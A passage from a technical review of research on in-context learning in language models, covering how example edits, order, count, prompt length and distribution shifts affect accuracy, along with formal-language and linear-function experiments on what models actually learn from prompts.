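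The logic and arithmetic tests come closer to that because the answers stayed the same. For ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight worked examples and shuffled the premises. This made almost no difference on easy puzzles. On hard ones, Qwen2.5 14B scored 56.5 percent without examples, 74.5 with unedited ones and 67.6 with edited ones, so the edits removed part of the benefit. Only 3 of 12 models scored lower on the hard puzzles with edited examples than with none, and two of those also did so with unedited examples.

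For arithmetic, the edits added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. When all 16 examples were edited, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on complex problems fell from 50.5 to 28.2 percent, while the 13B and 70B versions lost no accuracy. Irrelevant detail can greatly reduce a weak model's accuracy even when no labels are reversed. In most of the other tests with unchanged answers, accuracy fell much less than in the worst cases on film reviews.

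### Order and label frequency

The arrangement of correct examples can matter as much as their wording. Yao Lu and colleagues showed in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022) that reordering the same few examples can change a model's predictions substantially. A year earlier, Zhao and colleagues had found a similar effect in GPT-3 and traced it to two biases, one towards labels that are frequent in the prompt and one towards labels near its end. If three example reviews are labelled negative, positive and negative, both biases favour "negative" whatever the query is. Balancing the labels removes the first bias but not the second, because some label always has to come last.

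Qiu and colleagues also varied the position of their edited reviews. With 28 of the 32 reviews edited, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9 percent when the edited ones were in random positions and 58.1 percent when they came last, next to the query. They take this as a sign that smaller models are especially sensitive to recent examples. But Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.8 percent with the edited reviews last and 85.2 percent with them first. Strong sensitivity to recent examples is therefore not a general property of small models.

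### Gains from hundreds of examples

Once models could read far longer prompts than GPT-3 could, some researchers put thousands of examples or even a whole dataset in the prompt, as *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. The best-known early study is *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) by Agarwal and colleagues. It reported strong gains across tasks with up to hundreds of examples, in some cases approaching specialised systems, according to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) by Salim, Carlin and colleagues. Using the most examples did not always give the best results in Agarwal's study.

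According to *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the main results of *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) were that accuracy kept rising as examples were added, particularly on tasks with many labels, and that the order of the examples mattered less.

Adding examples helps more in tasks with many labels partly because the added examples keep introducing new labels. BANKING77, for instance, asks a model to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types. If all types are equally common, 8 random examples show about 8 of them, 77 examples show about 49, and 256 show about 74. In a sentiment classification task with two equally common labels, 8 random examples include both 99 percent of the time, so further examples mostly repeat labels already in the prompt.

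A larger set is also more likely to contain a close match for the query. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the BANKING77 examples that were either most or least similar to the query, and the similar ones consistently worked better. They also found that accuracy on four classification datasets rose steadily with the number of examples. But their graphs scale each curve by its own average and spread, so they don't show how many percentage points accuracy gained.

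Tasks with few labels can gain too. Ou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched the expected label.

| Examples | 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.3% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |

Guessing between two labels would score about 50 percent, so many of the zero-shot answers were probably in the wrong form. The first eight examples may have done little more than correct the form. The rise from 54.1 to 78.0 percent is better evidence that the model learned something about the task, though the gain didn't last as more examples were added. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the same model was still improving slightly at 1,024 examples. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, its accuracy fell from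 48.3 percent with 256 examples to 23.2 percent with 512.

### Early plateaus in translation

Translation into a language with little training text seems well suited to long prompts, because each example can supply new vocabulary. Salim and colleagues tested this with Javanese and Sundanese, using two models with about 8 billion weights that accept up to a million tokens. They took the examples and test sentences from different sources, as a translator working with so little text would probably have to. Earlier studies had usually taken both from the same source.

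Translation quality rose, then levelled off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, at most about 6 percent of the window. The average gain was about 0.04 on ChrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell once the examples filled more than half the window. With some types of examples, the Qwen model scored close to or below its zero-shot level, and its outputs suddenly became much longer. This suggests the model was failing to process such long prompts normally, whatever the quality of the examples.

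Among the types of text tested, translated sentence pairs worked best overall, and plain web text in the target language worked worst. But instructions with responses, written entirely in Javanese or Sundanese, did about as well as at least one of the sets of translated pairs. A prompt of fixed length holds about twice as much of the target language if it contains no translations, so some of the benefit may come from exposure to the language rather than from the translations.

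### Falling scores with five to nine examples

Accuracy can also fall after very few examples. In *LiFT*, Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026) asked models to detect changes over time in sequences of posts. One dataset tracks the moods of Reddit users, and another, from the forum Change My View, marks replies that changed someone's opinion. The table gives macro-F1 for Qwen2.5 14B before and after LiFT, a form of extra training on other tasks of this kind.

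| Examples | Moods, before | Moods, after LiFT | Opinions, before | Opinions, after LiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.38–0.39 | about 0.35 | 0.67–0.68 |

Ali and colleagues call both datasets out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from LiFT's training data. The examples still seem to come from the same datasets as the queries, so a mismatch between examples and queries is unlikely to have caused the decline.

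With five examples, the original Qwen model's score on opinion changes fell sharply. If about 15 percent of replies change someone's view, as the dataset's statistics suggest, a program that always answers "no change" would get a macro-F1 of about 0.46, and the model did worse than that. After LiFT, the same model improved with five examples, so the examples contained useful information that the original model couldn't use.

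The smaller OLMo 7B also got worse on opinions, from 0.49 with three examples to 0.36 with five to nine, but it improved slightly on moods. All these results come from fixed sets of examples, and the scores might have fallen at a different point with other examples. Each example can also include a long history of posts, so nine of them can contain far more text than nine film reviews.

### Length and competing questions

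Adding long examples increases both the amount of evidence and the length of the prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tried to separate the two effects on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Ministral 3 8B solved 87.5 percent of them without examples. The researchers then added solved problems, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the query. The similar problems were harder and had longer solutions.

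| Examples | Prompt length in tokens | Accuracy | Answers matching an example's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Random and retrieved examples did equally well at equal length, which suggests that length is the problem. But the last column suggests a more specific problem, since with three retrieved examples the model often solved one of the example problems instead of the query.

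For a cleaner test, Zhang and colleagues then wrote a close variant of each test problem, solved by the same method, and kept 318 pairs after checking them. A single such example improved accuracy substantially. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating that example or adding unrelated solved problems. Both changes helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below its level with no examples. They conclude that prompt length alone can cancel the benefit of a good example.

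Repeating a solved problem adds more than length, however. Each copy is another question that the model may answer by mistake, and its answer would be wrong for the test problem because Zhang and colleagues had discarded variants with the same final answer. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that neutral filler text did not hurt a model's retrieval of information from 32,000 tokens, with accuracy staying between 96 and 99 percent. Retrieval is easier than competition mathematics, and the paper also reports that padding with 4,096 tokens of blank space seriously hurt performance on another task. Still, long prompts are not always harmful, and solved examples are far from neutral filler because they have the same form as the query.

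The longer prompt doesn't explain why examples raise accuracy. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested how well models that read images could count objects and name colours and shapes. When blank images replaced the ones in the examples, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level on all three tasks, although the prompts were as long as before.

For a fixed number of tokens, many short examples usually work better than a few long ones. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) found that the short ones were generally more reliable on two question-answering datasets. On a third dataset, for an inference task, five of six models did best with shorter examples.

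### Many worked solutions

On reasoning tasks, the effect of adding examples depends more on the model. Chung and colleagues tested models with up to 128 worked solutions from MATH and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective stories. Models without a separate reasoning stage, including Llama 3.3 70B, were unstable and often got worse with more solutions. Reasoning models mostly improved. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2 percent with 16 solutions to 73.1 percent with 128, and it wrote 24 percent less reasoning of its own. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 65.8 percent with the same 128 solutions.

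There were exceptions among the reasoning models. Qwen3 14B fell from 76.0 to 72.7 percent on DetectiveQA over the same range, and GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76 percent on geometry. The main tables start at 16 solutions, so they don't show whether 128 solutions work better than none.

To check whether the models used the reasoning in the examples, Chung and colleagues kept each question and its correct answer but replaced all the reasoning with that of the first example. With 16 examples, this did no harm. With 128, it lowered geometry accuracy from 67.0 to 65.8 percent for Qwen3 8B and from 73.1 to 70.6 percent for Qwen3 14B. They take this as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures. But the effect is small, and Qwen3 8B kept most of the accuracy it gained between 16 and 128 examples even with the wrong reasoning. Much of that gain must therefore come from something other than the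 reasoning.

On the reasoning tasks, the questions most similar to the one being asked made worse examples than dissimilar or unselected ones, probably because two problems can look alike but need different methods. This may be one reason reasoning models did so badly in *From Harm to Help*, which retrieved the most similar problems as examples.

The order of examples matters more as worked solutions are added to a prompt, whereas in classification it matters less as examples are added. Chung and colleagues represented each example as a point in an embedding space, where texts with similar content lie close together, and traced the path from one example to the next. Paths with fewer sharp turns tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55 between total turning and accuracy. Choosing a smoother order raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4 to 80.8 percent with 64 examples,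 but only from 75.8 to 76.0 percent with 128.

Models generally did better with solutions they had written themselves than with solutions from the dataset or a stronger model, even when some of their own had wrong final answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. Agarwal and colleagues had already used model-written solutions in a method called reinforced in-context learning, which keeps only solutions with the right answer. According to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), this method beat ordinary examples across a wide range of prompt sizes.

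## Formal puzzles with shifted test inputs

Film reviews and school mathematics are familiar to language models from training, so a high score on them doesn't show how much a model learned from its examples. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) used puzzles about artificial strings instead. De Wynter gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 up to 100 examples, then had them label strings that resembled the examples to varying degrees. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of examples, but their order and the balance of their labels made little difference. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, though by less than the paper's emphasis on brittleness suggests.

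### Nine tasks and a controlled shift

In the PARITY task, the model labels a string of zeros and ones by whether it contains an even number of zeros. The string 0110 has two zeros and gets the label 1, while 0100 has three and gets the label 0. Changing any single digit reverses the label, so the most similar example in the prompt is a poor guide.

In Reversal, the model receives two sequences separated by `#` and must decide whether the second is the first with its symbols in reverse order. The symbols are deliberately meaningless, such as `gfx`, `chtte` and `%`, and are written without spaces. The correct label for `gfx%chtte#chtte%gfx` is 1, and for `gfx%chtte#gfx%chtte` it is 0. A program can solve PARITY by tracking only whether the count so far is odd or even, so a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, is enough. Reversal needs a pushdown automaton, which also has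 a stack for storing the first sequence.

Six of the other tasks also have two possible labels. In one, the model has to find the pattern "abcabb" in a string. In the others, it checks the result of a series of stack operations, a route through a graph, a vending machine's final balance, or moves in a maze (two tasks). In the ninth task, it has to calculate the vending machine's balance itself.

Automata also generated the data. A probabilistic automaton moves between states at random and adds symbols as it goes, so changing its transition probabilities changes which strings are common. De Wynter drew 2,000 training items from one distribution, P, and five test sets from distributions Q at increasing distances from it:

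δ = ‖P − Q‖∞

δ is the largest difference between a transition's probability in the examples and its probability in the test strings. If a transition has probability 0.05 for the examples and 0.50 for the test strings, and no other transition differs by more, then δ is 0.45. The test sets had δ values of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. The labelling rule never changed, so this is a query shift, a mismatch between examples and queries.

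De Wynter gave 5 percent of the items a wrong label, so a model that follows the rule perfectly scores about 95 percent. A score well above that would suggest the model had memorised the labels. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with several kinds of prompt. Some contained only examples, while others added a description of the task, the code that generated the strings, or worked chain-of-thought steps. "Word salad" prompts replaced the description with random words.

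### A very strict definition of learning

For a true labelling rule c, the error of a learner f on a dataset is the share of items where f(x) ≠ c(x). De Wynter counts the rule as learned if the error stays below some bound ε on data from any distribution over the same inputs, apart from a small probability γ of bad luck:

P(error of f on E ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − γ, for data E from every distribution Q

This definition adapts Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard framework from 1984. The change makes the requirement much stricter, though De Wynter describes it as one of notation. Ordinary PAC learning tests a learner on the distribution that supplied its training data, and Wies and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for in-context learning. De Wynter's version allows any test distribution Q. If a learner mislabels even one string, its error is at least 99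 percent under a Q that produces that string 99 percent of the time. Taken literally, the definition requires the right answer on every possible input, so someone who occasionally miscounts the zeros in a long string hasn't learned PARITY.

De Wynter also says that in-context learning fits the definition mathematically. This means only that a model with a prompt can be described as a learner of this type, not that its errors stay within the bound. De Wynter called in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm" in an earlier abstract but omitted the phrase from the final version.

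### Whether examples make the instruction irrelevant

De Wynter argues that the influence of the instruction should vanish as examples accumulate. Let p be the instruction, π₁ to πₖ the examples, x the query and Y its label. In slightly simplified notation, the argument rests on this formula:

P(Y | p, π₁, …, πₖ, x) ∝ P(p | Y) × P(π₁ | Y) × … × P(πₖ | Y) × P(Y) × P(x)

Taken literally, the formula predicts that the model will guess, however many examples it sees. It assumes that the instruction, the examples and the query are independent of one another once the query's label is known. The examples came from a separate random draw, so the query's label reveals nothing about them, and P(πᵢ | Y) is the same for both labels and cancels out. The instruction's factor also cancels, and P(x) doesn't involve the label. Only P(Y) remains, which is about one half in these balanced test sets. This defeats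 the argument that, with enough examples, their k factors should outweigh the instruction's single factor.

Examples are informative about a query because the same rule produced both sets of labels. The Bayesian calculation of Xie and colleagues allows for this by weighing possible rules, θ. With an instruction added, it becomes:

P(θ | p, π₁, …, πₖ) ∝ P(θ | p) × P(π₁ | θ) × … × P(πₖ | θ)

Treating the examples as independent is reasonable here, because they are separate draws once the rule is fixed. The instruction sets the starting odds between rules, and examples can outweigh it only if they distinguish between those rules. With 5 percent wrong labels, an example on which two rules disagree changes the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Three such examples change them by a factor of 6,859, enough to overcome an instruction that favours the wrong rule by 1,000 to 1. Examples on which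 the rules agree leave the odds unchanged, however many there are.

The distinction matters for shifted inputs because two rules may give the same result for every string in the prompt but different results for strings from another distribution. A correct instruction would then still be useful after 100 examples.

The word salad prompts, which replace the description with random words, are an experimental test. The table gives the best accuracy, averaged over models, with meaningful prompts and with word salad. The last column gives the best accuracy among three simple classifiers: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network.

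| Task | Best meaningful prompt | Random words | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Pattern matching | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Reversal | 61% | 51% | 72% |
| Stack operations | 73% | 56% | 72% |
| Vending machine, check balance | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Maze, check missing moves | 77% | 74% | not tested |
| Maze, check whole route | 63% | 54% | not tested |
| Route through a graph | 89% | 68% | not tested |
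| Vending machine, calculate balance | 16% | 8% | not tested |

Nonsense instructions scored within 3 points of the best meaningful prompt on four tasks and 8 to 21 points below it on the other five. On Reversal, models given nonsense instructions performed at chance. De Wynter counts most of the larger gaps as matches because they are about as large as the standard deviations, but some of those deviations are themselves large, up to 20 points on the graph task. Chain of thought was the best meaningful prompt for Reversal and the stack task, so the lack of worked steps in the nonsense prompts may explain part of the gap there. For the graph task and the whole-route maze, the best prompt was a plain description with examples. Replacing its meaningful words with random ones lowered scores by 21 and 9 points, respectively, so the description still mattered on at least these two tasks.

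### How much examples and shifts changed accuracy

De Wynter summarises the trends with the slopes of fitted straight lines but doesn't state their units. The slope for GPT-4 Turbo with examples alone is 12.8, which can't mean percentage points per example, because 100 examples would then add over 1,000 points.

The standard deviations indicate the units of the slopes for shifts. GPT-4o with chain of thought has a slope of −2.7 and a standard deviation of 4 points across the five test sets. A line that falls by 2.7 points from each test set to the next has a standard deviation of 3.8, close to the reported 4. If the fall were 2.7 points per unit of δ, the standard deviation would be less than 1. The slopes are therefore almost certainly in percentage points per step, where a step is the move to the next test set or the next number of examples. The same check suggests that each kind of prompt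 was tested with six different numbers of examples.

| Prompt | Slope per step, more examples | Approximate total gain | Slope per step, larger shift | Approximate total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | 8.3 | 42 points | −0.4 | 2 points |
| Description | 4.4 | 22 points | −0.5 | 2 points |
| Description and code | 4.5 | 22 points | −0.5 | 2 points |
| Automatically optimised description | 5.4 | 27 points | −0.5 | 2 points |
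| Chain of thought | 3.3 | 16 points | −1.4 | 6 points |

The number of examples therefore had a far larger effect than the shift. Even with chain of thought, the prompt most sensitive to shifts, accuracy fell by only about 6 points on average between the most similar test strings and the least similar, and by about 11 for GPT-4o. These averages include prompts with very few examples, where accuracy was already low, so accuracy could fall further with a good prompt. Results also varied widely, with an average slope of −1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.9 for chain of thought.

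Some of the gain from examples came from models giving readable answers more often. In the main results, de Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong, and with only two examples and no description, the models averaged 16 percent on PARITY, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. But when de Wynter left out unreadable answers, the overall slope of accuracy as examples were added fell only from 5.4 to 4.7, so most of the improvement came from models choosing the right label more often.

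Average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 examples on seven of the nine tasks. On four of those seven, it peaked at 100, the largest number tested, and might have kept rising with more. Min and colleagues, by contrast, found little gain beyond 8 examples on ordinary language tasks. The difference makes sense if their examples mainly identified a familiar task, since a model is less able to label arbitrary strings from memory.

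### Order, label balance and choice of examples

Shuffling the same examples barely changed the averages, whereas order has strong effects in some natural-language tasks. GPT-4o averaged 48 percent with both fixed and shuffled orders. However, an average over many shuffled orders doesn't show how much results would differ with a particularly good or bad order.

Examples that all had the same label did about as well. With no description, GPT-4o averaged 48 percent with one-label examples and 47 percent with the usual ones, which is surprising because a prompt with one label shows no contrast between the classes. Repeating that label would give about 50 percent every time, but the scores varied with the number of examples, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so some must have been well above 50. De Wynter doesn't explain how GPT-4o recognised the other class. The paper also describes the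 label shown as negative in one place and positive in another.

The choice of examples mattered more in another test. De Wynter normally used the same examples for every query, but also tried drawing a new set from the training data each time. GPT-4o's average then fell from 47 to 29 percent with examples alone, and from 63 to 59 percent with a description. De Wynter takes the lower accuracy as a sign that models learn the distribution they observe and don't generalise beyond it. But a model retains nothing between calls, so changing the set can't in itself lower accuracy. The average would have stayed the same if all sets were equally useful, so the fixed sets were probably better than a typical random draw. A description made up for most of the difference.

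The study also includes random labels, but these results aren't comparable with those of Min and colleagues because De Wynter randomised the labels of the test items as well as those of the examples. This left nothing to learn, and most prompts scored 50 percent or less.

### Longer strings and unfinished reasoning

In most tasks, a larger shift also made the inputs longer. The table gives average lengths in characters at both ends of the range.

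| Task | δ = 0 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 18 | 17 |
| Pattern matching | 40 | 179 |
| Reversal | 86 | 567 |
| Stack operations | 97 | 263 |
| Vending machine, check balance | 105 | 128 |
| Maze, check whole route | 429 | 498 |

Reversal had the greatest increase in length and the steepest average decline in accuracy, at 1.7 points per step. Longer strings are harder even for a model that knows the rule, so unfamiliar patterns can't explain the whole decline. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) raises the same problem for training data. If a corpus contains fewer PARITY strings, its distribution of lengths changes too, and either change could cause poor performance. De Wynter's PARITY strings stay the same length, so that task best isolates the effect of a shift.

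De Wynter capped chain-of-thought answers at 1,024 tokens, which could also explain much of the method's apparent weakness. The worked examples for pattern matching have a line of commentary for every letter of the string, at roughly 20 tokens a line. A 40-letter string would need about 800 tokens and just fit, but a 179-letter string would need about 3,600. A model that copied the method faithfully on the longer string would run out of tokens before giving its answer and score zero.

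De Wynter's own check fits this explanation, because chain of thought's sensitivity to shifts became hard to see once unreadable answers were removed. De Wynter attributes the sensitivity mainly to models focusing too much on accidental features of the examples. Repeating the test with a higher token limit would show how much of the decline remains.

### Comparisons with trained systems

The simple classifiers beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tested them, but they had trained on 2,000 items, while the language models' prompts contained at most 100 examples. The best language model still beat the best classifier on every task except PARITY, where the small neural network reached the 95 percent ceiling.

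The classifiers also got worse under shifts, again except on PARITY. This weakens de Wynter's explanation that the brittleness comes from the way a language model uses its prompt without storing the examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence against it in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion weights up to 1,024 strings from an artificial language, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, then tested whether the models assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones.

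Fine-tuning usually worked better than in-context learning when the test language was the same as the one in the examples. On different languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original. This shift differs from de Wynter's because the rules of the language change along with the strings.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that in-context results differed substantially between models and depended on which tokens made up the language. De Wynter, by contrast, found that the gap between models narrowed as the prompt included more examples. The two studies used different models and measures, so the narrowing may not hold generally.

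De Wynter treats performance gaps between related tasks as another sign of weak learning. The models' best averages were 94 percent on pattern matching and 63 percent on the whole-route maze task, though finite automata can solve both. This gap is weak evidence about in-context learning in particular, because tasks in the same formal class can differ enormously in difficulty. An automaton that detects "abcabb" needs only seven states, while one that checks routes through many different mazes needs far more.

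### Reasoning models and hidden rules

De Wynter's four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study excludes reasoning models. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to remain sensitive to shifts. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5, on a related problem without shifted test inputs. It used random automata with three states and three symbols, so the rules were unlikely to be familiar to the models.

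In one task, the model saw 30 symbols, the first 29 each followed by the automaton's output of 0 or 1, and had to predict the last output. In the other, it saw 30 valid strings and had to complete a new one. Gupta and colleagues compared the models with an n-gram program, which looks for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and predicts what usually followed. They also tried describing the automaton directly or as a puzzle about rooms connected by portals.

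| Predictor | Last output | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| 6-gram program | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| o3-mini, no description | 74.7% | 81.1% |
| o3-mini, automaton described | 86.1% | 58.2% |
| o3-mini, rooms puzzle | 92.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5, no description | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, automaton described | 96.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5, rooms puzzle | 96.6% | 87.5% |

Without a description, both reasoning models did worse than simple pattern counting. On the first task, a description raised GPT-5 to about the level of a program that checks every possible automaton (96.4 percent), so GPT-5 could work out the rule from 29 outputs when the prompt specified the kind of rule. The description plays the role of the starting odds in the Bayesian formula, and its effect shows that an instruction can still matter a great deal alongside dozens of examples. Descriptions were less reliable for completing strings,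 where o3-mini did worse with either description than with none. Most of these figures come from only 30 automata, so small differences mean little.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to state the hidden rules of modified chess, poker, dice and blackjack games after reading short transcripts. Most models identified over 90 percent of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 percent, while the reasoning models scored below 25 percent. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to badly chosen sub-questions, errors in answering them, and stopping at the wrong point. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because three of the four reasoning models were small versions or had only 32 billion weights, while their counterparts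 were full-sized commercial or open systems.

A model can also succeed without identifying the rule. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), some models performed well while showing almost no grasp of it. On one task, success rose and then fell as the prompt revealed more of the rule. These changes followed the chance that an example already contained the required item, which suggests that models copied it from the examples.

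De Wynter tested no ordinary prose and warns against applying the results directly to natural language. Prior training mattered even for the artificial strings. In a small check, a Qwen2 model with random weights scored zero on all five tasks, while the trained version reached 61.6 percent on PARITY with 20 examples and no description. With ordinary text, a model can also use what it learned about the words in training, so it may need far fewer than 100 examples and respond differently when the queries change.

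## Small transformers trained on known functions

De Wynter controlled the puzzles in the prompts but not what the models had trained on, so even success on a very strange rule wouldn't prove that a model had learned the rule from the prompt. Other researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch. They choose a family of mathematical functions, generate every training prompt from it, and test the model on functions inside or outside the family.

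### Linear functions with 20 inputs

Shivam Garg, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* Each of their prompts followed a different linear function:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The 20 coefficients w₁ to w₂₀ are the hidden rule. Garg and colleagues drew them and all the inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each prompt lists several inputs with their outputs and ends with a query. The model had the GPT-2 design but only 9.5 million weights, and it trained on 32 million of these prompts and no text.

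Twenty examples determine 20 coefficients exactly, so least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, makes no error with 20 or more. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Even the closest of the 32 million sets of coefficients used in training would have given an error of about 0.2, so in this setting, at least, the transformer must have learned a new function from its prompt rather than recalled one from training.

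Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts without retraining the model. The table gives errors with 40 examples. Least squares would make no error in any of these cases.

| Change to the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All example inputs have the same pattern of plus and minus signs | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

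The second row is a query shift, because the query usually has a different pattern of signs. The model did well under this shift but badly when all the inputs were much larger or smaller than in training. In 2023, Kartik Ahuja and David Lopez-Paz compared transformers with a simpler kind of network on the same task. The transformers stayed closer to least squares and did better under mild shifts, but both did poorly under severe ones.

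### Fitting the wrong family

All of these tests used linear functions. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and small neural networks, then tested each model on all three families. Every model reached almost zero error on its own family. On the other two, its error approached that of a function from its training family fitted directly to the same examples. A model trained on linear functions therefore responded to quadratic examples much as a linear fit would.

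The consequences are easiest to work out with a single input. Suppose a learner can only fit lines through the origin, y = ax, while the examples follow y = x² and the inputs are standard normal. The mean squared error of a line with slope a is:

E[(ax − x²)²] = a²E[x²] − 2aE[x³] + E[x⁴] = a² + 3

E stands for the average, and the averages of x², x³ and x⁴ are 1, 0 and 3. The best slope is therefore 0, with an error of 3. With n examples, the least-squares slope is:

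a = (x₁³ + … + xₙ³) / (x₁² + … + xₙ²)

As the number of examples n grows, the positive and negative cubes cancel out, so the slope tends to 0. The expected error on a new query is 3 + 15n / ((n + 2)(n + 4)).

| Examples | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.89 |
| 100 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.01 |

More examples bring the learner closer to the best line, but that line predicts zero for every query. A learner restricted to y = bx² would get every query right after one example. The prompt therefore contains enough information, but the first learner cannot use it because it can only fit lines.

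A linear learner can do better on some other unfamiliar functions. If the examples follow y = x³, the best slope is 3 and the error is 6, compared with 15 for always answering zero. The learner would improve substantially with more examples without representing a cubic rule. Rising accuracy on a new task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned that task, because the model may be approximating it with a familiar rule.

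Wang and colleagues also found a second piece of evidence that their models were fitting the training family. When the number of examples equals the number of coefficients, a linear fit has to pass exactly through every point, even when it can't represent part of the output, and its error on new inputs rises sharply. The models trained on linear and quadratic functions had the same peak in error at 20 examples when the test functions were unfamiliar. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had already proved that training a simplified one-layer transformer on linear functions produces a linear predictor, whatever the examples look like.

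However, the match with a fitted line is only approximate. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) found that once there were enough examples to determine the function, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than their transformer's, even on the kind of prompt the transformer was trained on.

Function families can also overlap. Garg and colleagues trained a model on functions computed by small neural networks and found that it could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.05 after 50 examples. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, because two units of such a network can reproduce any linear function exactly.

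### Invented labels by prediction and retrieval

Large models can learn to use meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues argue that this takes only two familiar steps, even though it looks like learning a new mapping. The model predicts which category the query belongs to, then retrieves an example from the same category and copies its label.

To test this, they gave each input a score from a hidden linear function, multiplied the score by 0.4, rounded it down and added an offset s. The result gave the label's position in a fixed list. For instance, scores of 3 and 4 both give label s + 1, while a score of 6 gives s + 2. The offset changed from prompt to prompt, so no label had a fixed meaning. They trained three models, with offsets ranging from 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 and 100 to 2,000. On offsets above 3,000, outside all three training ranges, the models trained on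 more varied labels did better. Training on many labels can thus produce a general ability to copy new ones.

When the hidden function was quadratic instead of linear, varied labels no longer helped, even though the prompt almost always contained the correct label. To copy that label, a model has to find an example that resembles the query, and the models still measured resemblance with a linear score.

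Wang and colleagues also looked for this limit in Llama 3 8B, which represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. They sorted 1,000 random tokens into ten classes with a random linear rule that used only the first 30 numbers, and picked ten arbitrary tokens as labels. The model's accuracy stayed close to 10 percent, the level of guessing, with up to 1,000 examples. Accuracy was far higher in a retrieval version, where the prompt repeated the same ten token-label pairs 20 times, so the model could find the query with its label earlier in the text.

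Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama failed because the rule was unlike anything in its training. To check that the task wasn't too hard, they trained a GPT-2 model on it, which did well, but with lists of 20 numbers instead of 4,096. A learner that doesn't know which 30 numbers matter has to consider all 4,096 with only 1,000 examples, and even an ordinary linear classifier would struggle with that. The classes also don't correspond to anything a reader could notice about the words. The experiment shows that Llama can copy a label much more easily than it can infer an arbitrary rule, but not whether Llama failed because the rule was unfamiliar or because the task was too hard.

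A smaller test has a similar weakness. Llama had to give answers spelled backwards, such as the reversed French translation of an English word, but it more often just reversed the English word. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the more familiar task, but reversing the English word is also easier, since it takes one step instead of two.

Other experiments seem to contradict the view of Wang and colleagues, such as the one in which models learned to recognise who wrote private messages. They reply that the training text may have included similar authorship tasks. Nobody can rule this out for a large language model. But if any success can count as a sign of something similar in training, the claim about large models becomes very hard to test.

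### Choosing among trained families

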